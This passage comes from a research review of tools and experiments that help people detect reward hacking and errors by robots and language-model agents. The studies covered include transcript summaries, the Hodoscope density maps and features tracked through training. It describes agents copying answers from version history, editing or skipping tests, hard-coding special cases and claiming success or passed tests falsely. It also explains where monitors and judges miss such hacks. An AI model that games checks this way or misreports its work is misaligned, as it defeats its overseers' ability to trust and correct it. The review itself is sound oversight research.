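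The ten experts produced 86.7% more preference labels with the overview than with pairs, and a slightly smaller share of those labels contradicted the task's true reward (10.8% against 12.8%). The trained robots earned an average reward of 1,043 with the overview and 648 with pairs, and seven of the experts got a better robot with the overview. With so few participants, Kompatscher and colleagues could not claim statistical significance for the difference in reward.

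The 86.7% figure is calculated over labels, and one verdict on two groups produces several labels. In the time the experts took to make 100 labels from pairs, they made about 187 with the overview. About 13 of the 100 were wrong, compared with about 20 of the 187. A mistaken verdict on a group produces several wrong labels that agree with one another, so the reward model may be more likely to learn from them than from scattered errors.

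The overview took more mental effort than pairwise comparison, which the expert who trained the best robot called "less cognitively demanding". Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, credits the overview with reducing cognitive load, which conflicts with what the experts reported. Some of the difficulty may come from the chart, which doesn't show a group's behavior until the reviewer selects that group. One participant suggested a preview that would play when the pointer passed over a clip.

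Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 clips per round. A random sample of 200 would probably include a hack that occurs in 1% of clips but miss one that occurs in 0.1%.

A larger experiment provides stronger evidence that an interface can improve feedback, although it did not use an overview. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to choose the better of two chatbot answers. Some saw the answers broken into short claims, with lines linking similar ones. Their choices matched the reference preferences 4.7% more often, but each choice took about 18 seconds longer.

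### An earlier tool for tuning rewards

Kompatscher's interface had a forerunner in 2024. Shi, Zhu and colleagues, in *Interactive Reward Tuning*, addressed the case where designers know which features of behavior matter but not how much weight to give each one. The reward is a weighted sum,

$$r = w_1\phi_1 + w_2\phi_2 + \dots + w_k\phi_k,$$

where each $\phi_i$ measures one feature. The tool generates behaviors from many combinations of weights and places them on a t-SNE map. Selecting a cluster shows its typical weights, sample videos and charts of how the robot moved. The design follows Shneiderman's rule of overview first and details on demand.

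In the designers' demonstration, a user wants a simulated robot to do the splits. The reward combines the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The map shows two clusters. In a video from the larger one, the robot keeps its body straight and falls over. The weights in this cluster favor straightness, so the robot earns reward for part of the pose without doing the splits. The charts show that the other robots in the cluster move nearly the same way, so the user can dismiss the whole cluster after watching a few videos.

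This resembles finding a reward hack, but it is only a demonstration by people who knew the tool and the goal. The evaluation had no human participants. Shi and colleagues placed 200 random points on a plane, picked one as the target, and had a simulated user search for it by repeatedly choosing the better of two clusters. After about 15 queries, this method got closer to the target than pairwise comparison did, scoring 0.954 against 0.929 under one model of human error and 0.972 against 0.904 under another, where 1 means finding the target exactly. The test assumed that the map represented the behaviors accurately, so it could not measure how often a distorted map would mislead someone.

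### Whether better feedback prevents hacks

An overview that improves people's feedback might prevent some hacks even if no one is looking for them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) show how this could work in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In one of their four test environments, a reward for average speed leads self-driving cars to block a highway on-ramp so that other vehicles can't merge. Their method corrects the reward using preferences between trajectories from the hacking policy and trajectories from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. It matched or outperformed every alternative they tested in all four environments. But a program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiment does not show whether people would have noticed the blocked ramp.

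More feedback is not always enough. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 preferences, also generated by a program. One task was to feed a person with a spoon. In most of the examples the spoon approached from the front, so the model learned to reward moving the spoon backward instead of bringing it close to the mouth. The model correctly predicted 97.6% of preferences it had not seen in training, but the trained robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head.

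*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) attributes such failures mainly to a shift in behavior. A reward model can be accurate on the behavior in its training data, but optimizing the policy leads to behavior the data did not cover. So the number of labels and their error rate, which Kompatscher and colleagues measured, can't show whether feedback will prevent a hack. The comparisons also have to include the hack or something close to it.

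An overview might help with that. Once the robot began moving the spoon behind the head, those clips could form a new group in the next round, and a reviewer could reject them together. This remains untested, because neither Kompatscher and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues planted a reward hack or asked anyone to find one.

An invented example shows when a view of clusters would help. Suppose a reviewer wants the one-legged robot to hop forward, and a round produces 160 clips. In 40 of them, the robot throws itself forward and lands on its face, which moves it a long way within a short clip. The joint angles in these dives are similar, so dynamic time warping puts them in one group that fills a quarter of the ring. The reviewer opens the group, sees the same dive repeated, and prefers a group of 50 clips that show hopping. That choice produces 50 labels that favor hopping over diving. Someone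 watching random pairs would have a 44% chance of seeing a dive in the first pair, but might take it for an occasional fall.

Suppose that in three of the 50 hopping clips, the robot's foot sinks slightly into the floor and a fault in the physics simulator pushes the robot forward. These clips look like good hops, and their joint angles are almost the same as those of normal hops, so the software groups them together. A reviewer who plays ten of the 50 clips has about an even chance of playing at least one of the three, and would probably not notice the foot. By preferring the whole group to the dives, the reviewer also approves the three faulty clips, and the reward model learns to favor them. If the fault makes the robot travel farther, later training could make it more common while the chart still shows one large group of successful hops.

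## Experiments on people checking the work of language-model agents

Checking a language-model agent takes much longer than judging a hopping robot from a clip of a second or two, so people often start from a summary of the agent's transcript. Several experiments published in 2026 tested how well people catch mistakes this way. Most of the mistakes were ordinary errors, such as a wrong price or a bug, so the results are only indirect evidence about reward hacking.

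### Three summaries of a web agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft tool whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its standard display lists every action in words, with short summaries and screenshots.

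In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and checked its work as they saw fit. They ended up with a wrong result in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes and ten of twelve attempts to compare the prices of aquarium tickets. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Another said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

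One participant did read the record and was still misled. The agent wrote that it had put three items in the shopping cart, but the browser showed two. Much of a transcript is the agent's own description of its actions, and reading that description does not verify what happened.

The second study tested three shorter summaries, which the researchers made by hand. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. A citation summary explained the answer in a paragraph with underlined phrases. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met, followed by the agent's assumptions. Participants could click on parts of any summary to open the relevant screenshots, and they always had access to the full transcript. They had to decide whether the agent's answer was correct.

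| Summary | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The flowchart is the closest to an overview, and people found the fewest errors with it. They often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's steps made sense. One wrote that "the overall process looks quite reasonable". But a sensible plan can go wrong in a single step, and the errors were in steps that looked the same in the flowchart whether or not the agent had done them correctly. For example, a box labeled "look up the child's price" doesn't show whether the agent found the price or guessed it.

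A list of assumptions makes such guesses visible. People using the specification also went back to the full transcript more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation summary), so some of its advantage may have come from extra reading. The ranking is uncertain because each design had its own tasks, only two of them with wrong answers, and the flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

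### Higher confidence with the same errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the transcript. Clicking a requirement scrolled to the evidence for it, and a green check mark, yellow question mark or red cross showed whether the agent had met it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the old one. Half the answers were wrong.

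The effect sizes below give each difference in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Old display | New display | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 (−0.52 to 0.94) |
| Time to recognize a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 (−1.54 to 0.12) |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 (0.01 to 1.88) |

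The difference in accuracy is two judgments. People got 37 of 48 right with the new display and 35 with the old one. The averages reported for each kind of answer imply that people recognized 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the improvement came entirely from the right answers. They rejected two of those with the old display and none with the new one.

The new display had a larger effect on people's confidence. With the old display, people were much surer when they accepted a right answer (5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64), so hesitation was a useful sign that an accepted answer might be wrong. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases (4.71 and 4.82), so hesitation was no longer a useful sign. This pattern is consistent with false reassurance, but the evidence is weak. Each figure for accepted wrong answers rests on eleven judgments by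 a handful of people, and the interval for the difference only just excludes zero.

The check marks may have contributed, because the researchers placed them according to the agent's own account. A requirement got a green mark whenever the agent wrongly reported having met it, and software that builds a summary from the agent's text would make the same mistake. People also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. The study may understate how much the new display can help, because participants could use a browser and many did the task themselves, whichever display they had.

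### Where programmers' checks broke down

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tracked step by step how people checked a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a bug that made the required tests fail, with a comment that pointed to the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, a bug that the tests did not catch. The researchers had told participants that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

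Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a usable result. They had seldom skipped checking altogether.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood the evidence | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

People who did not pass through all these stages fixed two further defects. The largest drop-off came at an early stage, when people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to check for. In one task, the program had to total a customer's charges but silently ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not reveal this defect, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

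These counts give rough estimates for the last two of the five conditions for noticing a hack, although the experiment used bugs rather than hacks. People reached the key evidence in 49% of tasks and understood it in 86% of those. Failing to reach the evidence was the more common problem, and a display that directed reviewers to the right place would address it, but the experiment did not include such a display. Other bugs might also give quite different figures, because the bugs varied widely in difficulty (people fixed one of them 8% of the time and another 75%).

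People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the defect, as it was for many people who judged the Ms. Pac-Man agents. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, averaging 4.14 when they caught the defect and 3.49 when they missed it. They also spent almost twice as long on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes against 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into fixing it.

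Programming skill mattered more than familiarity with AI. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often used agents did no better than those who seldom did. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks exposed the defect more often and they interpreted the results better. Practice may explain part of the gain, but the improvement suggests that reviewers could do better if someone told them what they had missed.

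A visible failure may also make people more careful, but only briefly. When a silent defect immediately followed a task with failing tests, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9.1%). Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, a reviewer who has just found a hack might be more alert when reading the next transcript, but return to normal after one or two transcripts without hacks.

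### Stepping in while the agent works

People can also supervise an agent before it finishes. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) uses interviews with 17 experienced developers to identify four kinds of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work and reviewing the result.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how much people delegated and how closely they were involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under strategies built around a plan, but those strategies did not help people as much with stopping a problematic action once it was visible on the screen. Whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognized that the moment called for their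 judgment.

Supervision can therefore prevent bad actions without helping people notice the ones that still occur, so a low number of incidents doesn't show that supervisors are good at spotting them. Noticing matters more in training. Nobody can approve a plan for each of the thousands of attempts in a training run, so most human oversight has to happen afterward, by reviewing the records.

### What agents leave out of their reports

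The message an agent writes at the end is the shortest summary of its work, but a poor signal of failure. *CURA* (2026), which presents an alarm system for agents that operate a computer, describes 71 failed runs of one such agent. The agent never reported that it had failed. It ended 64 of the runs by claiming success, six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped one.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with the logs of their actions in 5,851 real coding sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, the reports referred to 9.4% of the actions. A language model given only the report and asked to list the kinds of action in the log scored 0.20 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

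Any summary has to be shorter than the log, and most of the missing actions were probably harmless. But a reviewer can't pick out the bad sessions by a report's length or detail. Reports were only 1.6 percentage points less complete in sessions where the developer later had to change the agent's code. If one action out of 59 is an edit to the tests, a report with four claims may well omit it.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports describe what the agent planned instead of what it did. They reduced the plan $P$, the log $L$ and the report $R$ to sequences of six action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. Let $\text{LCS}(R,P)$ be the length of the longest sequence that appears in both $R$ and $P$ in the same order, with gaps allowed, and let $|R|$ be the length of the report. Their index is

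$$\frac{\text{LCS}(R,P)}{|R|} - \frac{\text{LCS}(R,L)}{|R|}.$$

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, change it and run the tests. It then reads the file and changes it twice without running the tests, but reports that it followed the plan. The report matches the plan in three places out of three and the log in two, so the index is 3/3 − 2/3 = 1/3. A positive index means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

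The index averaged close to zero, but it rose as agents departed further from their plans (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation comes from how the index is calculated. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, everything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so the index cannot be positive. The sessions with the largest departures are better evidence, because their reports tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work the agent did.

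Some claims in the agents' reports had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests passed when it had only searched through the test files, and another reported opening a request to merge its code when it had not. It is unclear how often this happens, because the language model that checked the claims against the logs was much more lenient than a human reader. An overview based on agents' reports would repeat such claims and omit most of the actions a reviewer might question. Basing it on the log of commands and file changes avoids both problems.

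### What tests of new transcript viewers measured

Several new tools do work from the log, but their designers have mostly tested whether people find them convenient.

*AgentGUI*, by Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026), shows running agents as workers in a cartoon office. Clicking on a desk opens a feed of the agent's actions, a timeline, its files and its commands. Eight people used this tool and an existing dashboard to answer questions about transcripts, such as how long the agent had spent on a step. They took 90 seconds per question and got 93% right with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80% with the dashboard, though one very low score with the dashboard accounts for some of the gap in accuracy. The questions came with directions on where to look. This made the comparison fairer, but it meant that participants didn't have to work out where to look, the stage at which most of the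 programmers' checks failed. The result shows that people can find a specified fact faster with AgentGUI, which would help them investigate once they suspected a problem.

*TraceView* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) draws a program-repair agent's transcript as a graph of thoughts, actions and results. Users label the links, for instance to mark where the agent misread a test result, and can then show only links of one kind. If the person labeling the graph understood what was happening, it would be easy to see a thought about passing the tests that leads to an edit of the tests. Five researchers tried the tool and answered a survey. They rated it more efficient than raw logs (median 5 out of 5), but their ratings of whether they could interpret the graph without guessing ranged from 1 to 5. The survey did not measure whether they found anything wrong with the agent.

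*InconLens*, by Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026), is closer to an overview because it compares repeated runs of the same task. A language model proposes shared milestones, such as "found the exchange rate", and the user corrects them. The display then shows which runs reached each milestone and what the agents did on the way.

In a demonstration, a developer who had helped with the design examined five failed attempts by an agent to rebalance an investment portfolio. Some runs had stalled while looking up prices on websites, and others had got further by writing a script to fetch them. The developer narrowed the search step by step, then opened the raw logs of the stalled runs and found that a website had blocked the agent with a test meant to keep out bots. Five other experts later followed a set sequence of tasks on the same case and praised the tool, but Yan and colleagues did not score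 their conclusions or compare the tool with another.

Milestones could make reward hacking easier or harder to notice. A run that reached the final answer without obtaining the data would stand out. But the software identifies milestones that recur across runs, so it might not mark an odd action in a single run, such as opening a file of answers.

### Ordinary errors and reward hacks

Users run into reward hacking in everyday work. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of agents failing their users. They classed 127 of these (1.9%) as "deceptive optimization", in which the agent appears to succeed without serving the user's purpose. In one case, a user asked an agent to make failing tests pass, and the agent marked the tests to be skipped. The researchers also surveyed 73 experienced users, and 4 of the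 17 they asked about this kind of failure had experienced it. Both figures exclude hacks that users didn't notice.

The survey also found that people expected more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice, but they were judging short written scenarios and didn't have to detect anything. Still, there is reason to think that reward hacks are harder to catch than ordinary errors in one respect. Failed tests alerted the programmers most reliably, and an ordinary error sometimes makes a test fail. A reward hack by definition gets a good score, so it always resembles a silent defect. Training on human approval can also make wrong outputs more convincing, as it did with the grasping robot.

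Hacks in a training run are also likely to be rarer than the mistakes in these experiments, where at least a third of the agents' answers contained a hidden mistake. The participants also knew their job was to judge correctness.

In other respects, hacks are easier to catch. A person had to find out the right price to reject the aquarium answer, while a reviewer who sees a deleted test only has to know that the agent should have left it alone. A policy that has learned a hack will also tend to repeat it, so the same suspicious action can show up in many trajectories, whereas participants in these experiments judged one piece of work at a time.

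The error rates are therefore probably too high for hacks that involve an obviously forbidden action, as long as the reviewer sees the agent's actions and not just its report. For hacks that look like honest work, such as a program that gives the right output only for the test cases, the rates are probably too low. A flowchart of that program's development would show the agent reading the task, writing code and passing the tests, as it would for an honest program.

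## Case studies in which a display exposed reward hacking

Researchers have used overviews to find cheating in real agent logs, including one exploit that nobody had reported before. The people reading the displays had usually built them, so these cases show what an expert can find with an overview.

### How Hodoscope builds its map

Hodoscope is meant to find misbehavior that nobody has described in advance, whereas Docent and Inspect Scout search logs for behavior that an investigator specifies. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) illustrates the need for such a tool with a coding agent that looked up the correct fix in its project's version history. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 called this action "a routine investigation step" and recognized the problem only after the researchers had described the exploit. Their post announcing the tool, *hodoscope visualization for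 efficient human supervision* (2026), adds that automated judges often accepted an agent's sophisticated excuse for a hack. Hodoscope therefore leaves the verdict to a person.

The software first splits each transcript into actions, each a command and its response. A language model then summarizes every action in two lines of about ten words, one for what the agent did and one for its likely purpose. The model is instructed to leave out file paths, library names and other project details. As a result, when two agents search for a function in different programs, their actions get nearly the same summary and appear together on the map.

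Even without these details, the summaries that Zhong and colleagues published distinguished tests from other code. For example, one reads "Edited a unit test assertion by replacing an expected list value".

A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, and t-SNE places all the lists on one flat map, which introduces the distortions described earlier. If one group of transcripts is much larger than another, the software temporarily copies points from the smaller group so that the larger one doesn't determine the layout.

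Next, the software estimates how densely each group fills each part of the map. It replaces every point with a small, smooth hill and averages the hills in each group, so a group gains nothing by having more actions. If $\hat f_g(p)$ is the resulting density of group $g$ at point $p$, and there are $K$ groups, the density difference is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g} \hat f_{g'}(p),$$

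which is the group's own density minus the average density of the others. Here is an invented example with three models.

| Place on the map | Model A | Model B | Model C | Density difference for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the tests | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 − 0.21 = −0.01 |
| Reading the version history | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.06 − 0.005 = 0.055 |

The software colors positive differences red and negative ones blue, and a red patch appears over the version-history commands. Model A runs the tests far more often than it reads the version history, but all three models run tests, so the part of the map for test commands almost disappears.

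A reviewer chooses a group, looks for red patches and clicks on points to read the actions behind them. From there the reviewer can move back and forth through the transcript. For people who prefer a reading list, the software can also put a group's actions in order. It starts with the action where the density difference is greatest. After that, it scores each remaining action $i$ by

$$w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert,$$

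where $x_i$ is the action's position on the map, $S$ is the set of actions already listed, and the weight $w$ increases with the density difference. The action with the highest score comes next. The second factor, the distance to the nearest listed action, prevents the list from filling up with near copies of the first entry.

### Copied answers in Commit0

The benchmark Commit0 tests whether agents can build software from scratch. Each agent gets a real project with most of the code removed and has to write the missing code. The setup left the project's version history in place, so an agent could look up the original code and copy it.

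Zhong and colleagues compared the actions of 15 models on this benchmark. When they displayed the density difference for MiniMax-M2.5, they saw a red patch of version-history commands. They opened several and found that the agent was locating the original code and copying it. OpenHands, the organization that had run the tests, then changed the setup so that agents receive the project without its history. *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* (Neubig, 2026) gives the results before and after the change.

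| Model | Score before | Score after | Running time before | Running time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three, and each of the other models solved two fewer. Neubig takes the smaller drops as a sign that those models also used the version history to some extent. Those drops are weaker evidence, because a model's score could change by two tasks between runs by chance, and the list includes only models whose scores fell.

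Anyone reading MiniMax-M2.5's transcripts would have come across the hack almost immediately, because about 17% of its actions (163 of 940) exploited the version history. A simple bar chart would also have shown that its running time was less than half that of any other model in the table. OpenHands publishes the transcripts of all its tests, but the flaw was still unknown when Zhong and colleagues found it. The map may have helped mainly by making it practical to check many models at once.

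### Two known exploits found again

Zhong and colleagues also tried the tool on two logs in which others had already found cheating. One came from SWE-bench, a benchmark that asks agents to fix known bugs in real software. The first tests of the model iQuest-Coder-V1 used outdated copies of the projects, whose version history contained the fixes. The tool mapped iQuest's 4,006 actions against 7,853 actions by four other models. The commands that listed the version history formed a distinct cluster, though they made up only 2% of iQuest's actions.

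The other log came from ImpossibleBench, whose tests contradict the instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. This comparison used a single model, GPT-5, with about 26,000 actions on the impossible tasks and 7,000 on the original versions. The map showed several clusters specific to the impossible tasks. In some, the agent had edited the tests. In others, it had added special cases to the program, or hidden variables that made the program behave as a particular test required.

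Each investigation took the researchers less than ten minutes, and they never opened more than 12 actions. They describe the rediscoveries as blind tests of the tool, but Zhong and Raghunathan had helped create ImpossibleBench, so they already knew how models cheat on it. Someone seeing the same clusters for the first time might have needed longer to understand a hidden variable with a plausible name.

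### How much reading the map saved

To measure effort, Zhong and colleagues wrote rules that recognize clear cases of cheating, such as a command that edits a test file. They checked how far down the tool's reading list the first case appeared. They repeated this ten times, each with a random half of the data and a new map. They also tested versions of the tool with one part removed. The table gives the average position of the first case.

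| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | iQuest on SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Without any density (variety only) | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| With weaker language models | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |
| *Share of actions that match the rule* | *17.3%* | *1.1%* | *3.3%* |

The results for random order match what we would expect from the shares in the last row. If 1.1% of actions are hacks, a reader should find the first one after about 1/0.011, or 91, actions. With the full method, a reader finds the first hack 6 to 23 times sooner than in random order.

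The saving was smaller than these ratios suggest, because a single action is short. The researchers also report how much text a reader would cover before the first case. Their figures imply that someone reading in random order would cover less than a tenth of the length of an average transcript on Commit0, about a third on SWE-bench and about two and a half times the length on ImpossibleBench. A map could save far more reading if a hack occurred in one action out of 100,000, but a hack that rare might not form a visible patch.

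The measurement also starts with the right group selected, whereas a reviewer with 15 models might have to look through several displays to find it. It counts a hack as found once it appears on the list, whether or not a person would recognize it. On ImpossibleBench, an average of only 1.2 of the first 20 actions matched the rule, so a reviewer who misread one clear case would often not have seen another. The rule covered only edits to test files, so the 20 may also have included other kinds of cheating.

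### Which parts of the method mattered

Hodoscope compares groups of logs, but the comparison made a large difference on only one of the three logs. On ImpossibleBench, the first hack moved from position 4 to position 62 when the software ignored the comparison group, though results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 72 across the ten repetitions. On the other two logs, a list that started with the densest parts of the target group's own map did about as well as the comparison. The hacks in those logs were a few nearly identical commands, which probably formed tight clumps on the map. Edits to tests vary more and look more like other edits, so picking them out requires a comparison with ordinary tasks.

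Summaries made the most difference for iQuest. Without them, the first hack appeared at position 31, no better than random order, probably because the actions clustered by project. Choosing actions only for variety did worse than random order on all three logs, so a tool that shows reviewers the most varied set of clips may lead them to unusual but harmless ones at the edges of the map.

Replacing the language models with weaker ones from 2024 made little difference. Running the full method on the 11,855 actions in the SWE-bench comparison cost about $35, or roughly $3,000 per million actions, so someone using it on a long training run would probably have to process only a sample of the actions.

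Experiments on automated judges also provide evidence that comparing transcripts helps reveal hacks. In *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026) gave language models 517 coding transcripts, about half of which contained a hack. The best judge, GPT-5.2, had a macro F1 score of 45% when it saw one transcript at a time and 63% when it saw them in groups. This score falls with both missed hacks and false alarms. Judges did better when more of the transcripts in a group were free of hacks, which suggests that they used those transcripts as a reference. People might do the same, but the experiment tested only models, and another model had written the transcripts on request.

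### What the map would miss

A hack that all the groups use to the same extent does not show up in the density difference. If all 15 models had copied code from the version history equally often, there would have been no red patch, and the benchmark would have been even less trustworthy. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that a hack in only a few transcripts may not form a cluster. Without a suitable comparison group, reviewers can use only the group's own density, which worked well on two of the logs and badly on the third.

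A red patch can also be harmless, for instance when one model prefers a different way of debugging. Harmless patches would be common in training, where many differences between an early and a late checkpoint are improvements. All three logs came from tests of finished models, so there is no evidence yet on how many harmless patches a reviewer of a training run would have to rule out.

Only team members took part in the reviews, and every log was known or later shown to contain cheating. The studies therefore can't provide either of the two numbers needed to calculate false reassurance: how often a typical user would miss a hack, and how confident people become when they look at a map with no suspicious patches.

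Hacks found on the map can also be used as examples for automated judges, with mixed results. Zhong and colleagues added six examples from ImpossibleBench to the judges' instructions. At a 5% false alarm rate, GPT-4.1 then caught 44% of hacks, up from 36%, but the stronger GPT-5.4-mini caught only 58%, down from 86%. They suspect that the examples made the stronger model focus too narrowly on particular tricks. A similar narrow focus may explain why the students who were given hypotheses to test missed the gorilla.

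### Tracking features through a training run

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied logs from two runs in which they trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and compete for territory. Only one run improved the model's play. Each run lasted 25 steps, and together they produced 6,400 trajectories of about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each.

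To condense these, the researchers had a second language model, Gemma 3, read the transcripts and analyzed its internal activity with a sparse autoencoder. If the list of numbers $x$ describes the model's activity at one token, the autoencoder computes

$$z = \max(0, Wx + b),$$

where $W$ and $b$ come from earlier training and the maximum applies to each entry separately. The list $z$ has about 262,000 entries, called features, and almost all of them are zero at any given token. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of text, such as royal titles or offers of alliance. A language model then labels the features and groups related ones. The overview consists of curves that show how active a feature or group was at each training step.

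One feature responded to duplicate messages. The agent earned 0.02 points for each message it sent during part of the game and 1 point for capturing a supply center, the territory that decides who wins, so sending the same message fifty times earned as much as a capture. While looking into this, Yan and colleagues noticed that the agent had also begun to write duplicate entries in its private diary, which earned no points. A second feature responded to those entries, and the curves for both features rose together late in training. A simple text search for duplicates confirmed both trends.

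Yan and colleagues conclude that a rewarded hack can spread to similar actions that earn no reward. This could help reviewers notice the hack, because the unrewarded copies might be easier to spot. Repeated messages could pass for persistence in negotiation, but there is no reason to write the same diary entry twice. However, the evidence comes from a single run, and the two behaviors might have a common cause, such as the model becoming more repetitive in general.

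The features could also have given an early sign that the other run was failing. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, but one feature differed between them from step 6 onward. It responded to the command that ends a phase of the game. The agent in the successful run had learned to use this command, and the other agent had not. Yan and colleagues found this feature after they knew which run had failed. With so many features to choose from, some will differ early between any two runs. The result would be more convincing if the same feature predicted the outcome of new runs.

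### Whether people could use the features

To evaluate their descriptions of how behavior changed during training, Yan and colleagues ran two tests with people. In the first, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated 54 descriptions without knowing which method had produced them. They found 90% of the descriptions helpful when a language model had written them from summaries of the games, 85% when they were based on groups of features, and 63% when they were based on single features.

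Thirty-two volunteers saw pairs of short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and had to say which came later. They judged each pair first without help and then with a description such as "increases with training: aggression". Without help, they were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. Of the 18 descriptions tested, eight raised their accuracy and ten lowered it. People got every answer right with a description of how the agent divided the map into spheres of influence, and every answer wrong with one about the agent having less trouble with its tools.

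Averaged over all 18 descriptions, accuracy was about 48%, the same as without help. Accuracy averaged about 57% with the 12 descriptions based on groups of features and 32% with the six that a language model had written from summaries. The developers had rated the ones written from summaries slightly more helpful.

There were only 277 answers, so the figure for any single description is very uncertain. The excerpts were only 250 tokens long, too short to show a strategy that unfolds over a whole game, which put the descriptions from summaries at a disadvantage. The task also didn't require anyone to find a hack. Even so, the experiment is direct evidence against judging an overview by how helpful experts say it is. A true statement about the whole run can mislead people about an excerpt where the behavior doesn't appear.

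### Defining when a hack begins

Reviewers who find a hack in a training run need to know when it started so that they can return to a checkpoint saved before then. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built training runs in which they could calculate when the hack started. A language model judged each answer against a written list of criteria, called a rubric, and its score served as the reward. The researchers added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had an irrelevant property, such as containing a particular word or praising itself. In six of eight runs, the trained model learned to exploit the bonus.

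Their definition of the onset combines two measurements. Let $G(t)$ be the average bonus per answer at step $t$, and $M(t)$ the share of high-scoring answers that contain the trick. After smoothing both curves, they take the onset to be

$$t^* = \min\{t : G(t) \ge a \ \text{and}\ M(t) \ge b\}.$$

For example, with $a = 0.10$ and $b = 20\%$, the hack begins at the first step where 20% of all answers earn the bonus and 20% of the high-scoring answers contain the trick.

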